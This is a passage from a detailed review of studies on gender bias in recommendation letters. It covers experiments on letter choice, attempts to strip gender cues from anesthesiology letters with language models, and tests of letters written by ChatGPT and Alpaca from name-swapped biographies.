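Recommenders as a whole showed no clear gender gap in the letters they chose. Economists were 2.8 percentage points less likely to choose the ability letter for Julia than for Thomas, with a standard error of 6 points. Online, the gap was 0.4 points in women's favor. The economists' result is compatible with both no gap and the 3.5-point gap the group had found in its archive.

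Hochleitner and colleagues changed their conclusion between drafts of their paper. In the March 2025 abstract, they wrote that the experiments "confirm that recommendations are gendered". By August, they wrote that the experiments showed no such pattern in the full samples, and they put more weight on differences among recommenders.

The researchers asked the economists whether they had read any of five papers on gender in academia and called those who knew this literature "informed". In the online experiment, they asked participants whether men and women tend to be characterized by ability, by effort or by both. They classed those who linked men with ability or women with effort as "stereotyped".

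| Recommenders | Gap in choosing the ability letter for women, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Economists with informed views | +13.5 |
| Economists with uninformed views | −14.4 |
| Online, non-stereotyped views | +7.6 |
| Online, stereotyped views | −14.9 |

These opposite gaps largely cancel out, which would explain why the full samples show no gap. Uninformed economists mostly gave Julia the neutral letter where they would have given Thomas the ability letter, and they chose the grindstone letter about equally often for both. So the experiment reproduces the archive's shortage of ability letters for women, but not its surplus of grindstone letters.

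The online recommenders with stereotyped views also responded differently to men's and women's quiz scores. Of those recommending a man, 30 percent gave him an ability letter if he scored 5 out of 10, and 69 percent did if he scored 7. For women, the shares were 28 and 35 percent. These 280 recommenders were split across six combinations of gender and score, so each percentage is based on only about 50 people.

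Hochleitner and colleagues acknowledge that they had not planned to split the recommenders by gender views when they registered the experiments, which makes a chance result more likely. However, the same split gave the same pattern in two separate groups of people, and the difference between the two kinds of recommender was significant in both (p = 0.02 and p = 0.001).

The measures of gender views are a bigger problem. One of the five papers used to class economists as "informed" was the group's own study of reference letters, so some of them may have known that women's letters tend to stress effort and may have chosen the ability letter for Julia to compensate. The researchers asked the online recommenders what they thought most recruiters believed about men and women, not what they believed themselves, so a "stereotyped" recommender may be someone who expects prejudice in others and tries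 to work around it.

The tactical explanation has some support. The researchers offered a reward for correctly guessing which letter recruiters would prefer. Among online recommenders with stereotyped views, 64 percent picked the ability letter when the candidate was a man and 26 percent when she was a woman. Recruiters in fact liked the ability letter slightly more for women than for men. When the researchers compared only recommenders with the same beliefs about what works, the gap among uninformed economists shrank from 14.4 to 2.9 points, and no gender gap in letter choice remained significant.

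But recommenders answered the question about recruiters after choosing a letter, so someone who had just given Julia the neutral letter might say that letter works best in order to be consistent. The researchers can't tell how often the belief came before the choice, and they suggest that people may adopt beliefs that justify what they already want to do. They propose telling recommenders that ability letters work best for women, which would cost little, but they did not test whether this changes the letters.

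### Direct and systemic discrimination

Hochleitner and colleagues combined the two halves of their experiments using a method from *Systemic Discrimination: Theory and Measurement* (2022), by the economists Aislinn Bohren, Peter Hull and Alex Imas. In this method, direct discrimination means recruiters treat a man and a woman with the same letter differently. Systemic discrimination means equally good men and women have different letters, and recruiters take the letters at face value. Either kind can favor men or women. Madera and colleagues had described a systemic pattern without using the term. Their readers rated men and women alike lower when letters raised doubts about them, but writers raised more doubts about women.

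Suppose that equally good men and women apply for a job, and that each has either an ability letter or a grindstone letter.

| Invented figures | Ability letter | Grindstone letter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of men with this letter | 60% | 40% |
| Share of women with this letter | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that a man with this letter is hired | 50% | 30% |
| Chance that a woman with this letter is hired | 54% | 34% |

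The recruiters favor women by 4 percentage points whichever letter they have. Yet 42 percent of the men get hired (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30) and only 40 percent of the women (0.3 × 54 + 0.7 × 34). To split the gap, ask how many women would be hired if recruiters treated them exactly like men with the same letters. The answer is 36 percent (0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 30). Then

direct = 40 − 36 = +4

systemic = 36 − 42 = −6

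total = 4 − 6 = −2

A company that looked only at its recruiters would find that they favored women, but would miss that the letters more than offset this advantage. The calculation is valid only if the men and women are equally good. Otherwise, some of the −6 could come from accurate descriptions of the applicants, so the method is hard to apply to an archive.

Hochleitner and colleagues paired each recommender's choice of letter with a random recruiter and repeated this 1,000 times. They counted the candidate as hired if the recruiter preferred that letter. The results are in percentage points, and a plus sign means the result favors women.

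| Recommenders included | Direct | Systemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All economists | +3.13 | −2.01 | +1.12 |
| Economists with informed views | +3.40 | +4.23 | +7.63 |
| Economists with uninformed views | +2.79 | −7.44 | −4.65 |
| All online recommenders | +0.38 | +0.96 | +1.34 |
| Online, non-stereotyped views | +0.10 | +4.03 | +4.13 |
| Online, stereotyped views | +0.99 | −6.19 | −5.21 |

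The researchers conclude that when recommenders have uninformed or stereotyped views, differences between letters are a bigger barrier for women than unequal treatment by recruiters. In the full samples, the systemic part is −2 among economists and +1 online, both reported without margins of error. The −2 comes from the gap in letter choice that the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

The direct part can't capture a recruiter's preference for hiring Julia over Thomas regardless of her letter. Each recruiter had to pick one of three letters for candidates of one gender, so the three shares add up to 100 percent for both women and men. The direct part is positive among economists because their recruiters liked the ability letter more for Julia than for Thomas, and most recommenders chose that letter. The separate rating from 0 to 10 is better evidence that recruiters favor women.

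### Language models in place of people

According to Hochleitner and colleagues, Bohren and colleagues added an application to a later version of their paper that uses large language models to illustrate how gendered recommendations affect hiring. Models suit this work because the calculation needs many letters that differ only in the candidate's gender, and many decisions about each letter. Professors will supply only a few of these before they lose patience or guess the study's purpose.

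However, the results apply to people only as far as the model behaves like them. Hochleitner and colleagues found that the outcome for women changed direction depending on the recommenders' views and beliefs. A model that imitates the average person could miss this variation, and one with stronger stereotypes than most professors would exaggerate the harm. Experiments with models are therefore a good way to show how the two components combine, but human data are needed to measure how large they are in actual hiring. The economists' survey and the online labor market provide some of those data.

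### From an experiment to a hiring committee

The experiments with fixed texts show that wording can affect a reader's preference. The candidate was the same in every version, so differences between candidates can't explain why both groups of recruiters preferred "bright and creative" to "hardworking and dedicated".

It is less clear how much this matters to a committee. The economists surveyed compared three versions of the same person, while a committee compares different people. By the third paragraph, many of them must have realized that the experimenters were interested in "bright" and "hardworking", which might be two words out of a thousand in a real letter. The candidate was also outstanding, with a median rating of 9 out of 10 for the likelihood of an invitation with all three letters. The wording affected which letter recruiters liked best, but probably had little effect on whether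 this candidate would get an interview. It could matter more for a borderline candidate, but the survey didn't include one.

The stakes in the online experiment were real but small, and the job was a general knowledge quiz with a two-minute limit, where hard work makes little difference. A recruiter who prefers the letter praising ability for a quiz might prefer the letter praising hard work for a job that takes years of laboratory research.

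The recommenders' task was also artificial, since they picked one of three ready-made texts for a stranger and had no reputation to protect. A real advisor has usually known the student for years, so the experiment may overstate how much stereotypes influence the people who know a candidate best. It could also understate the problem, because only 8 percent of the invited economists took part, and they were less senior and more often women than the people who write most letters. Hochleitner and colleagues reweighted the survey to correct for seniority, gender and university rank, but they couldn't correct for participants' interest in the subject.

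In all of the wording experiments described here, each reader decided alone, whereas committees discuss their candidates. Madera and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Morgan and colleagues in which readers who had to explain their ratings of applicants showed less gender bias than readers who did not.

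## Removing gender from 8,992 anesthesiology letters

Several of the researchers mentioned earlier hid applicants' gender from readers by removing names and pronouns, which works only if the rest of the letter doesn't reveal it. Charlotte Alexander and colleagues tested this in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*. They edited letters sent to one large American anesthesiology residency program, then trained language models to guess each applicant's gender from the edited text. The archive has 8,992 letters, 2,787 for women (31 percent) and 6,205 for men (69 percent), based on the gender applicants reported.

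An earlier, smaller study, *Text Mining for Bias* (Alexander, 2022), compared more than 3,000 recommendation letters for applicants to an anesthesiology program. Letters for women more often mentioned acts of service, and letters for men more often described professionalism and technical skill, although women and men had equal average test scores. After Alexander removed all the words that state gender, a machine learning program could still predict the applicant's gender better than chance.

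### Turning "he" into "she"

Explicit gender markers are words that indicate gender, such as names, pronouns, titles and kinship terms. Alexander and colleagues replaced the names with fixed placeholders. For the other markers, they merged two published lists of gendered terms, which include less obvious entries such as "actress" and "fraternity", and wrote search patterns that also caught variants such as "she's" and "mothers!". They then converted every male term to its female counterpart, so all 8,992 letters seemed to be about women.

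| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | "Mr. Daniel Reed was president of his fraternity, and he was a respectful medic in the military before he became a father." |
| Names replaced | "Mr. NAME NAME was president of his fraternity, and he was a respectful medic in the military before he became a father." |
| Male terms converted | "Ms. NAME NAME was president of her sorority, and she was a respectful medic in the military before she became a mother." |
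| Implicit cues masked | "Ms. NAME NAME was president of her sorority, and she was a (blank) medic in the (blank) before she became a mother." |

"Respectful" and "military" are implicit gender cues. They don't state gender, but a program can use them to guess it because both are more typical of letters for men in this archive.

The researchers considered neutral words such as "they" and "them" but decided that these could break the grammar and make the letters read unnaturally. Instead, they converted everything to female terms, which kept the sentences fluent.

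The conversion changes only men's letters, so any mistake it makes marks a letter as a man's. For example, "his" can correspond to "her" or "hers". A program that always picks "her" turns "a colleague of his" into "a colleague of her", which few people would write about a woman. A model could learn to spot such errors. *Bias in Bios* (2019), a study that predicted people's occupations from their biographies, instead deleted first names, pronouns and titles. Deletion leaves awkward gaps, but they look the same for both sexes.

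### Always answering "male"

Alexander and colleagues trained three models, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and Llama 2, on 80 percent of the letters, used 10 percent to adjust the settings and tested the models on the remaining 10 percent, about 900 letters. DistilBERT is a compact version of BERT, the model that Liu and colleagues used on emergency physicians' comments. RoBERTa is a relative of BERT, and Llama 2 is much larger, with 7 billion parameters. The models processed at most 512 tokens, or word pieces, of each letter, somewhat less than 400 words, so they may have missed the closing paragraphs of longer letters, the part that Eberhardt and colleagues considered most informative in letters about economists.

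DistilBERT predicted the applicant's gender correctly for 99.9 percent of letters when the researchers had replaced only the names. After they converted the male terms, it was correct for 63.3 percent.

Because 69 percent of the letters are for men, a program that always answers "male" has an accuracy of 69 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin flip. All three models scored below 69 percent on the de-gendered letters. The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of "up to 68%", which is also below 69 percent and doesn't appear in the paper's results for these letters.

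Macro F1 is a fairer measure. It combines two quantities, calculated separately for each gender. Precision is the share of the letters a model labels "female" that really are for women, and recall is the share of women's letters that it labels "female". The F1 score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for women and men. For DistilBERT, the women's score was 0.41 and the men's 0.74. A program that always answers "male" scores 0.82 for men but zero for women, since it never finds any, so its macro F1 is only 0.41. A program that ignores the text but answers "female" at random for 31 percent of letters gets about 0.50.

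| Text | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only names replaced | 99.9%, 0.999 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Explicit markers converted | 63.3%, 0.577 | 61.0%, 0.553 | 61.2%, 0.561 |
| SHAP words also masked | 59.7%, 0.550 | 58.5%, 0.550 | 69.0%, 0.408 |
| Tf-idf words also masked | 61.0%, 0.563 | 55.5%, 0.530 | 68.5%, 0.407 |
| Always answering "male" | 69.0%, 0.408 | 69.0%, 0.408 | 69.0%, 0.408 |
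| Answering "female" at random for 31% | 57%, 0.50 | 57%, 0.50 | 57%, 0.50 |

Each cell gives accuracy and then macro F1. The last two rows follow from the proportions of men and women in the archive.

The claim that models guess gender "better than chance" is right on macro F1 but wrong on accuracy, if chance means the best guess without reading the letters. DistilBERT labeled 40 percent of the women's letters "female" but only 26 percent of the men's. That 14-point gap is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck if the letters are independent of each other. The signal is still weak, since DistilBERT was right only 41 percent of the time when it answered "female", compared with 31 percent for a random guess.

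### Which words gave the gender away

The researchers used two methods to find the words that the models used to predict gender. One was SHAP, which estimates how much a word contributed to a model's prediction. It compares the predictions for a letter with and without the word, repeats this for many combinations of the other words, and averages the differences. Words that pushed the models toward "female" included "humanitarian", "delightful", "wonderful" and "children", while "respectful", "military", "combat" and "humble" were among those that pushed them toward "male".

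The other method, tf-idf, doesn't involve the models. The researchers merged all the letters for women into one document and all the letters for men into another, then compared each word's scores. Nearly every common word appears in both documents, so tf-idf's extra weight for rare words has little effect. The scores mostly reflect how often letters for each sex use a word.

These lists don't match the stereotypes from the early faculty letters. "Outstanding", "bright", "research" and "leadership" were more typical of letters for women, as were "compassionate" and "warm". "Humble", "calm", "hard" and "ethic" were more typical of letters for men, and the last two probably come mostly from phrases about hard work and work ethic. This fits the other residency studies, in which words about competence mostly favored women. The differences are small: "outstanding", for example, scored 0.127 for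 women and 0.111 for men.

The list of women's adjectives begins with "identifi", apparently a fragment of a placeholder word that the researchers had put into the letters, and also includes "identifier". Writers may have named women more often, but part of the difference still came from cleaning the letters.

The researchers also counted how often masking a single word changed DistilBERT's prediction. Masking "leadership" switched the prediction from "male" to "female" about nine times and from "female" to "male" three times, so they conclude that the word pushed the model toward "male". But their tf-idf scores show that "leadership" is more typical of women's letters. The two measures also conflict on "research". Neither is a reliable guide to which words are gendered, because the masking counts are tiny and a word's effect on the model depends on the words around it.

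### Masking sixty words

For each method, the researchers replaced the ten highest-ranked nouns, verbs and adjectives for each gender with a marker for a hidden or unknown word, then retrained the models. Retraining gives a model the chance to learn other cues.

DistilBERT's macro F1 fell from 0.577 to 0.550 with the SHAP words masked, and to 0.563 with the tf-idf words masked. RoBERTa's fell from 0.553 to 0.550 with the SHAP words masked, and to 0.530 with the tf-idf words masked. Since the test set has only about 280 letters for women, the margin of error is roughly 0.03 either way, and most of the drops are too small to distinguish from noise. RoBERTa's average recall for the two genders rose from 0.55 to 0.57 after the SHAP masking.

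Llama 2's macro F1 fell much further, by 15 points, but its accuracy rose from 61.2 to 69.0 percent. After SHAP masking, both scores match those of a program that always answers "male". After tf-idf masking, they match those of a program that answers "female" for about four of the 900 letters and is wrong each time. The model had stopped distinguishing between letters. This can happen when one group is much larger, because always naming that group is right most of the time. The drop therefore doesn't show that the masking removed gender, and DistilBERT could still detect some in its masked letters. The researchers nevertheless count Llama 2's drop as evidence that the models relied heavily on the masked words. Training on equal numbers of letters for men and women would probably have prevented the problem.

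Masking also removes information that a residency program needs. The top tf-idf words include "outstanding", "clinical", "knowledge" and "anesthesia". An invented sentence such as "She has outstanding clinical knowledge of anesthesia" would become "She has (blank) (blank) (blank) of (blank)". The researchers acknowledge that people may struggle to read such letters and suggest that only software should evaluate them.

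Gender is hard to remove from resumes as well. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) used applications to eight American IT firms and matched 174,000 men with 174,000 women who had similar skills and experience. It used the same accuracy score as Eberhardt and colleagues, the share of woman–man pairs that a program ranks correctly. A simple word-based program scored 85 percent on the full text and 75 percent after the researchers removed names, gendered words and hobbies. A language model scored 82 percent on the stripped text. The researchers then deleted the words that this model relied on most.

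| Most telling words deleted | Resume pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| 1,000 | 78% |
| 10,000 | 72% |
| 20,000 | 64% |
| 40,000 | 54% |

A second program, which predicted callbacks, worked as well as before until the gender score fell to about 70 percent, and then got worse. Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain the gender model after each deletion, so a retrained one might have found cues the old one ignored. Masking 60 words in the anesthesiology letters was a light edit by comparison. The models in that study are also old by 2026 standards, and a stronger one might recover more.

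### Letters for the same applicant in training and testing

Residency applicants usually send several letters each. Alexander and colleagues say they divided the letters randomly and don't mention keeping each applicant's letters together.

If each applicant has three letters and the software randomly assigns 80 percent of letters to training, then for any letter in the test set, there is a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.2²) that at least one of the same applicant's other two letters is in the training set. Suppose three letters for one woman all mention a medical mission to Honduras. A model trained on two of them can learn to associate "Honduras" with "female" and classify the third correctly from a detail specific to that applicant, without learning anything about how people describe women.

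*REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, warns about this problem in patient data and recommends keeping all samples from one patient on the same side of the split. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, took the same precaution with resumes written by language models, keeping those based on the same job profile together.

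It is impossible to say how much this affected the anesthesiology results. The effect can't be large in absolute terms, because DistilBERT's average recall was only seven points above the 50 percent expected from guessing, but it could account for a good part of those seven points. "Humanitarian", "military" and "combat" are biographical details that several people writing about one applicant would mention. Running the test again with each applicant's letters grouped together would settle the question with little extra work.

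The researchers also chose which words to mask partly based on the test letters, because they calculated the SHAP scores for DistilBERT and RoBERTa on the full set of letters. This can make masking look more effective than it would be on new letters.

### A predictable gender and an unfair letter

Even if the signal is real, a letter that reveals gender isn't necessarily unfair. *TaCo* (2023), which tests methods for hiding gender from classifiers, uses about 400,000 biographies of people in 28 occupations. A person's occupation alone is enough to guess their gender with 62 percent accuracy. Even an accurate biography therefore reveals some information about gender, because men and women are unevenly spread across occupations.

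The same applies to the letters, since more of the men may have served in the armed forces and more of the women may have worked with children. Alexander and colleagues sorted the letters' sentences into 251 topics and trained a model using only which topics appeared in each letter. Its macro F1 was 0.55, close to the 0.577 DistilBERT achieved using the words. This suggests that much of the signal comes from what the letters are about, although a topic can also be a kind of praise.

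The researchers had neither the applicants' full files nor the residency program's decisions, so they couldn't check whether a "humanitarian" applicant had done more humanitarian work than others, or whether any of these words affected who got a place.

Bernstein and colleagues tried to separate subject matter from praise in their own search for gendered words. Two of the researchers independently reviewed 405 words used differently in letters for men and women, without knowing which sex each word was associated with. They dropped words that don't express a recommendation, including "family" and "neuroscience", which may only reflect a research specialty, and kept 63. The same procedure would probably remove "pediatric" and "military" from the anesthesiology lists but keep "delightful" and "humble".

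Leininger and colleagues gave language models 30 anonymous job profiles, each under 40 different names, and asked for German resumes. After they removed the names and neutralized gendered German nouns, classifiers could still reliably tell the resumes with male names from those with female names. Because the same profiles were used with male and female names, the difference must have come from the models rather than the applicants.

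### Programs that learn from past decisions

Being able to predict an applicant's gender becomes a practical problem when a program learns from past decisions how to score applications. The best-known example is Amazon's recruiting tool. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, described it for Reuters from interviews with five people familiar with it. From 2014 an Amazon team built programs that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained the programs on resumes the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had realized that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral.

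The programs had learned to mark down resumes containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited them to ignore those terms, but they could still have discriminated in other ways. The programs also favored verbs more common on men's resumes, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, both because of the gender bias and because the tool recommended unqualified people, almost at random. The company said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

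Parasurama and Sedoc explain that this kind of bias requires both prejudiced decisions in the training data and a model that can tell men from women. De-gendering reduces the model's ability to do so, and a rough calculation shows how much that could help. Suppose a past committee invited 40 percent of the men and 30 percent of equally good women. A program that reads pronouns could learn to score women 10 points lower. Now suppose the program is given only de-gendered letters and recognizes women as well as DistilBERT did. Letters it labels "female" would get a score of 35.9, because 41 percent of them are for women, and the others would get 37.3. Since it labels many letters wrongly, women's average score would be only about 0.2 points below men's.

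Converting the explicit markers would thus remove nearly all of the effect of the committee's prejudice in this example, even though gender can still be predicted "better than chance". A real program would see several letters and a resume for each person, and resumes reveal more about gender. It would also penalize men whose letters resemble women's.

Universities have used such programs on recommendation letters. *GRADE* (Waters and Miikkulainen, 2013) describes a system that scored applicants to the computer science PhD program at the University of Texas at Austin by predicting the admissions committee's decisions. Words such as "best", "award" and "research" in the letters predicted admission, while "good", "class" and "programming" predicted rejection. The system predicted 87.1 percent of decisions correctly, but its developers point out that predicting rejection for everyone would have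 been correct 84.4 percent of the time. *The Diverse Cohort Selection Problem* (2017) describes a similar classifier, trained on three years of graduate admissions, that used the applicant's sex and the length of the letters as inputs.

When Waters and Miikkulainen included applicants' gender as a feature, their system gave it zero weight, and they concluded that the department's decisions were based on academic merit. But their method, like the LASSO regression used on the British economics letters, drops any feature that adds too little to the others. Gender could have received zero weight because it made no difference or because other features already conveyed the same information. Critics quoted by Inside Higher Ed argued that other features could convey gender, pointing to women's colleges and the letters themselves. The university stopped using the system in 2020, saying it had become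 too difficult to maintain.

### The case against relying on erasure

Alexander and colleagues don't recommend erasing gender as a solution on its own. Their practical objection is that removing every gender cue would also remove good qualities and important experiences. If a woman had led a humanitarian project, her letter would lose the evidence of it because other women had done similar work.

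They also object in principle that erasure treats a person's identity as something to switch off, and that employers may use it instead of changing how they hire. Here they draw on Drage and Mackereth (2022). *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* examines the marketing of companies that sell AI hiring tools. Drage and Mackereth argue that a program can't isolate and remove gender and race, because they shape what employers look for. An employer whose idea of a good doctor comes from the men it has always hired will still have that idea after the names are removed. Their evidence is what companies say about their products, so it doesn't show how candidates fare with or without de-gendering.

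Alexander's view seems to have shifted. The 2022 article ended by proposing a computer system to help employers "identify and eradicate bias". The 2026 paper says that a purely technical solution may be impossible. It suggests more diverse evaluators, training on implicit bias, and using the software to warn reviewers when a letter contains a lot of gendered language. The study did not test such a warning on reviewers. If the warning relied on the tf-idf lists, it would count "anesthesia" as masculine and "leadership" as feminine.

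## Recommendation letters written by ChatGPT and Alpaca from Wikipedia biographies

Researchers who study automated writing seldom use real recommendation letters, because the letters are confidential. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, use them as an example of data that is hard to get. They point out that a letter on the public web either was never meant to be there, which makes it unethical to use, or was written as a teaching example, which makes it unlike a real one. Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, looked for a large public collection of human-written letters and found none.

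Biographies are easy to get, so researchers give a language model someone's biography and ask for a letter. They can publish the prompts and letters so others can check the work, and they can write the same life story for a man and for a woman. But a biography of a famous person is very different from what a supervisor knows about a student.

### How public text can lead to gendered letters

A language model learns to predict the next word from the words before it. It can write gendered recommendation letters even if its training text contains no real ones, as long as the words around "she" and "he" differ in that text.

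Small differences in word choice add up over a letter. Suppose that each time the program could describe a person's character, it has a 3 percent chance of picking a communal word for a woman and a 2 percent chance for a man. If a letter has 20 such points, 46 percent of the women's letters and 33 percent of the men's would contain at least one communal word.

Wikipedia is a common source of training text, and its articles describe men and women differently. *It's a Man's Wikipedia?* (2015) reports that articles about women discuss marriage and divorce disproportionately often, and *First Women, Second Sex* (2015) reports that men's biographies have more content about thinking. In *Men Are Elected, Women Are Married*, Sun and Peng (2021) used software to pick out events in the "Career" and "Personal Life" sections of celebrities' articles. For writers and actors, "divorce" and "wedding" were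 among the events most typical of women's career sections. For example, when the actors Loretta Young and Grant Withers eloped in 1930, the marriage went under "Career" in her article and under "Personal Life" in his.

Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute, quoted in Scientific American's *ChatGPT Replicates Gender Bias in Recommendation Letters*, thinks biased training text explains gendered letters. This is plausible, but none of these studies traces a word in a generated letter back to its source. Later training matters too, because companies adjust a model after it has learned from public text, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (Bolzoni and Capraro, 2026) cites earlier research that attributed a gender skew in OpenAI's models to this stage rather than to the original text.

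### Letters for Kelly and Joseph

In 2023 Yixin Wan, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and five colleagues published *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, an early test of recommendation letters written by AI. They used ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and Alpaca, a small model from Stanford University. Much stronger models have long since replaced both, so the results describe the models of 2023.

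In the smaller of their two experiments, Wan and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a detailed reference letter for a person described only by name, gender, age and occupation, such as Kelly, a 20-year-old female student. They combined two names (Kelly, female, and Joseph, male) with five ages from 20 to 60 and 12 occupations, which gave 120 letters, 60 for each name.

They counted words from nine lists and compared the two sets of letters using odds ratios, as Dutt and colleagues did for geoscience letters. The odds are the number of words on a list divided by the number of words not on it, and a ratio above 1 means the listed words were more common in Joseph's letters.

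| Word list | Some of its entries | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine | "lead", "logic", "confiden*" | 1.25 |
| Agentic | "assert", "outspoken", "confiden*" | 1.18 |
| Ability | "talent", "genius", "research" | 1.08 |
| Leadership | "manage", "lead", "led" | 1.07 |
| Standout | "best", "most", "outstanding" | 1.06 |
| Professional | "career", "office", "business" | 1.00 |
| Communal | "help", "warm", "caring" | 0.91 |
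| Feminine | "gentle", "polite", "child" | 0.85 |
| Personal | "family", "mother", "husband" | 0.84 |

Every ratio except the one for professional words is in the direction the stereotype predicts. The researchers call these associations significant, but they report no significance tests or margins of error. Suppose Kelly's letters had 100 agentic words and Joseph's, at the same total length, had 118, which is between one and two per letter. The ratio would be 1.18, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.9 to 1.5, so the true ratio could easily be 1.

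Nine of the ten agentic entries are also on the masculine list, so the two highest ratios largely count the same words. One shared entry, "confiden*", matches a stock phrase in recommendation letters that expresses the letter writer's confidence rather than the candidate's. For example, a printed letter for Joseph includes the sentence "I can confidently say that he is one of the finest writers".

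The experiment used only one name for each sex, so it can't separate gender from anything else ChatGPT associates with "Kelly" or "Joseph". The paper opens with a pair of letters that call Kelly a "well-liked member" of her community and Joseph a "natural leader". Those letters came from prompts about 22-year-old students at UCLA, and they aren't among the 120, since 22 isn't one of the listed ages.

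None of the nine lists covers grindstone words, so the experiment can't show whether ChatGPT copied the habit of stressing women's diligence, the pattern economists had found most consistently. The printed letter for Joseph calls him "dedicated, hardworking, and reliable" and praises his work ethic.

### Six thousand swapped biographies

For the main experiment, the researchers gave the models a biography to work from. They started with WikiBias, a collection of Wikipedia sections that Sun and Peng built from articles on 10,412 celebrities. Using it unchanged would have introduced Wikipedia's own bias, since its career sections mention more weddings for women than for men.

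Wan and colleagues therefore created a balanced version, WikiBias-Aug. They made separate lists of the men's first names, women's first names and surnames in the collection. For each celebrity, they picked two paragraphs at random from the career and personal sections, which kept the prompts short. They then wrote a man's and a woman's version of the text by drawing a new name from the lists and changing the pronouns to match. The result was 3,014 biographies of men and 3,014 of women, with equal numbers in every occupation.

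The prompt told the model that it was a "prestigious" member of the person's profession and asked it to write a recommendation letter based on the biography.

The name swap is the main strength of the study because differences between the letters can't come from the applicants' records.

The swap was incomplete, though. The researchers describe changing only names and pronouns, which would leave other explicit gender markers in place.

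| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | "Laura Kent won a prize for best actress in 2004. She left the stage when her husband fell ill." |
| Woman's version | "Maria Novak won a prize for best actress in 2004. She left the stage when her husband fell ill." |
| Man's version | "David Novak won a prize for best actress in 2004. He left the stage when his husband fell ill." |

The man's version contradicts itself, and a model may resolve the contradiction either way. Alexander and colleagues used long lists of gendered terms to avoid such contradictions when they edited the anesthesiology letters.

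The researchers also wanted to hide who the people were, partly to keep the models from adding information from their training data. But one printed letter recommends "Kiril Renner", an actress who starred in *The Story of Adèle H.* at 19, later made *Possession* and *Queen Margot*, won five César awards and recorded an album with Serge Gainsbourg. These details plainly identify her as Isabelle Adjani. Kiril is usually a man's name, yet the letter uses "Ms. Renner". Either the name was on the women's list, or ChatGPT's output didn't follow the swap because the biography included the word "actress" or because the model linked the career to Adjani.

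A printed letter by Alpaca recommends a man called Christoph Walters, best known for playing "Shug Walters" in *The Color Purple*. The character is a woman, Shug Avery, played by Margaret Avery. The software had replaced "Avery" with "Walters" everywhere, including in the name of the role.

Errors like these probably make the gap between men and women look smaller than a clean swap would, because both versions keep traces of the same real person.

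### Who the letters are about

Comedians, actors, dancers, models, podcasters and musicians make up 72 percent of the biographies. The rest are writers, chefs, athletes and artists. There are no doctors, scientists or economists, and few celebrities need a recommendation letter. Looks and charm are also normal subjects in writing about actors and models, so some of the differences might not appear in letters for a laboratory job.

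This affects the best-known result, a ranking of the nouns and adjectives most typical of each sex. ChatGPT's lists include "beauty", "delight", "warm" and "stunning" for women, and "expert", "integrity" and "reputable" for men. Scientific American reported these words and called the people in the letters "hypothetical employees", without mentioning that most of the biographies came from show business.

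The rankings fit the stereotype less closely than the selected words suggest. The ten adjectives most typical of men also include "kind", "generous", "humble" and "charming", and "kind" is on the researchers' own communal and feminine lists. "Humble" and "respectful" were more associated with men in the anesthesiology letters as well. Many of the top nouns, such as "father" and "actress", only indicate the person's gender. The ranking also favors rare words, because a word that appears three times in one group and never in the other has an extreme ratio.

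The researchers then used word embeddings, which turn words into lists of numbers, to check whether the words typical of women are close to women's names and to family words. All eight scores were in the expected direction, from 0.39 to 1.01 on a scale from −2 to 2. But they ran this check only on words that fit one of the nine lists, most of which they had built around stereotypes. Words chosen that way are likely to look stereotyped, so the scores add little evidence.

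### Sorting out failed letters

ChatGPT always produced a usable letter. Alpaca and two other models the researchers tried, Vicuna and StableLM, sometimes returned nothing, repeated one word over and over, or wrote something else, such as more biography. The researchers kept a text only if it met three conditions:

- It wasn't empty.
- It had no long unbroken strings of characters.
- It contained the word "recommend".

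By these rules, 70 percent of Alpaca's texts passed, compared with 25 percent of StableLM's and 8 percent of Vicuna's. The researchers dropped StableLM and Vicuna and kept 4,228 letters by Alpaca and all 6,028 by ChatGPT.

The third rule is weak. One of the published failures is a biography of an actress that ends with a request to "write a letter of recommendation". If the software searches for the string "recommend" anywhere in the text, this biography would pass.

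Filtering can also undo the balance that the gender swap created. If Alpaca failed more often on the men's versions of actresses' biographies, for example, the remaining letters for men and women would no longer describe the same careers. The researchers don't report success rates by gender, so Alpaca's results are less reliable than ChatGPT's.

### Formal, positive and agentic sentences

Wan and colleagues compared whole letters using three classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. Each classifier labeled every sentence, and the researchers compared the share of sentences with a given label in men's and women's letters.

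| Measure | What it stands for | What the classifier learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Formality | Professional tone | Posts from Yahoo Answers, a question-and-answer website |
| Positivity | Strength of praise | Sentences from film reviews |
| Agency | Agentic as opposed to communal language | Biographies rewritten by ChatGPT |

A classifier can do badly on text unlike its training material. Serrano and colleagues give the example of "runs for a long time", which praises an electric toothbrush but not necessarily a film. Nearly all recommendation letters are positive and formal, and a classifier that only separates positive from negative text can't distinguish "a capable actor" from "the finest actor of his generation". Such a classifier is therefore a poor substitute for the grades in the geoscience study, which separated good letters from excellent ones.

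The researchers had to build the agency classifier themselves. They took biographies from *Bias in Bios* and had ChatGPT rewrite each one twice, once in agentic and once in communal language. They then trained BERT on about 600 texts to tell the two kinds apart. It was right about 90 percent of the time on only about 60 held-out texts.

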